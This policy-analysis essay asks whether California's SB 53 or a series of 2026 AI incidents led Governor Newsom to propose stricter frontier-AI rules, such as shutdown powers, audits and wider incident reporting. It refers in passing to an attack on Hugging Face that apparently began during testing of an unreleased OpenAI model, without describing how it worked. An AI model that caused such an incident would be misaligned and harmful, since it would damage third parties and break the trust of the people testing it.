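A company risks little by welcoming a report without legal text. The cuts to SB 53 came after companies and trade groups had exact wording to argue over. Their positions on Becerra's bills in 2027 will be better evidence of what they accept.

### Did SB 53 or the incidents cause it?

In 2024 the legislature was already willing to require shutdown capability and yearly audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Anyone who credits SB 53 with the November proposals therefore has to explain how it changed Newsom's mind or led his advisers to propose something they otherwise would not have.

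SB 53 could have led to California's return to frontier AI by showing Governor Newsom that developers would obey a safety law without leaving the state. But in his announcement he cited the dozens of recent incidents, which also provide the kind of evidence he found lacking in 2024. Under the emergency office's reading, SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The timing also supports the incidents as the cause. Newsom issued his order 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and SB 53's first public incident summary and first yearly recommendations were not due before 2027.

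Some policymakers responded to the incidents later than others. On August 24, a month after the attack, amendments removed the state safety standards from SB 813, McNerney's auditor bill. The session also ended without the wider reporting duty that OpenAI had requested on August 21. Less than three months later, Newsom's report recommended both state standards and wider reporting. If alarm about the attack had been enough by itself, legislators would probably not have weakened SB 813 in August. They may have lacked time in the last week of the session, or the later incidents and the Anthropic resignation may have mattered more than the first attack.

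Some of California's activity in 2026 began before the incidents. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers were already promoting two bills on outside assessments (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). Although the two auditor laws that Newsom signed in September came after SB 53, they started as bills in February 2025, months before it passed, so they are poor evidence that SB 53 led to further regulation.

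SB 53 more clearly influenced the wording of the proposals. The September order raised the question of how to verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. The November report proposes shortening the law's reporting deadline, widening its definition of an incident, extending its whistleblower protections and funding CalCompute, the public computing project that the law created. The report's priorities also match those that Ziosi and her co-authors had published eight days earlier, after studying how to implement SB 53.

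But officials would normally build on whatever law they had, so this wording shows that SB 53 affected the form of the proposals, not that the state would have done less without it. The shutdown duty and mandatory audits appeared in SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, and the proposed limit on AI that builds AI has no counterpart in either bill.

If the incidents alone were enough to cause a response, governments with no frontier AI law should have responded too, and Congress did, at least by introducing bills. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

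Yet the bill fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outside customers, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran had probably written most of the bill before they heard about the attack. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident and uses a $500 million revenue threshold, the same figures as SB 53. Lieu and Moran may have taken them from the California law. If so, SB 53 influenced a shutdown bill in Congress, which had no frontier law of its own.

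Evidence from other states is thinner. Five governors took steps on AI standards in a single month that autumn. Only California, New York and Illinois have a law like SB 53, so at least two of those governors lead states without one. But an order on AI standards may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Some evidence points the other way. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*, reports that policymakers from the three states with frontier laws jointly called for independently verified limits on the pace of development. Those states are also large and Democratic, and their legislators were interested in AI before the laws passed, so the joint call does not show that the laws mattered.

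### The election and Newsom's ambitions

Newsom released the report in Washington and asked Congress to adopt it or treat it as a minimum standard. CalMatters describes him as widely expected to run for president, which could explain why he wanted a law before leaving office and why he presented the proposals as a contrast with President Trump.

Newsom's opposition to Trump does not explain why he changed his position. He was already using AI policy against Trump in June 2025, when his office announced the earlier expert report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, and he then signed a disclosure law. His ambitions probably affected the 2026 proposals by making him responsive to public alarm, most of which came from the incidents.

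The November election came too late to prompt the September order, although Newsom could have read the polls beforehand. The election may matter more for what happens next, because AI's importance to voters gives Becerra a reason to keep his promise.

### What the sequence rules out

Newsom and Becerra both want much stricter AI rules. Legislators at an October hearing called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). This contradicts the strongest version of the ceiling argument, that SB 53 would leave California's leaders with no will to do more.

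SB 53 may still have delayed stricter rules by making AI safety look settled until the incidents reopened the question. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law, which is consistent with this. Without SB 53, the July attack might also have prompted demands for a complete safety law instead of arguments about the definition of a reportable incident. The legislature has not voted on the November proposals, so its support for stricter rules is also untested.

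The sequence cannot show that SB 53 acted as a ratchet either. The incidents explain the timing better, and SB 1047 is the more likely source of the shutdown and audit proposals. SB 53's clearest contribution was a set of definitions, deadlines and offices that the state could amend quickly. That may have saved months of drafting, which is useful when AI changes so fast, but it is a smaller effect than creating the demand for stricter rules would have been.

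The 2027 legislative sessions will allow a better comparison. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. California, New York and Illinois are not among the six, because Democrats already controlled them. If several of the six adopt shutdown powers or mandatory testing as quickly as California does, a modest first law was probably unnecessary. If California, New York and Illinois move well ahead, their existing laws may have helped, although their longer interest in AI could also explain the lead.
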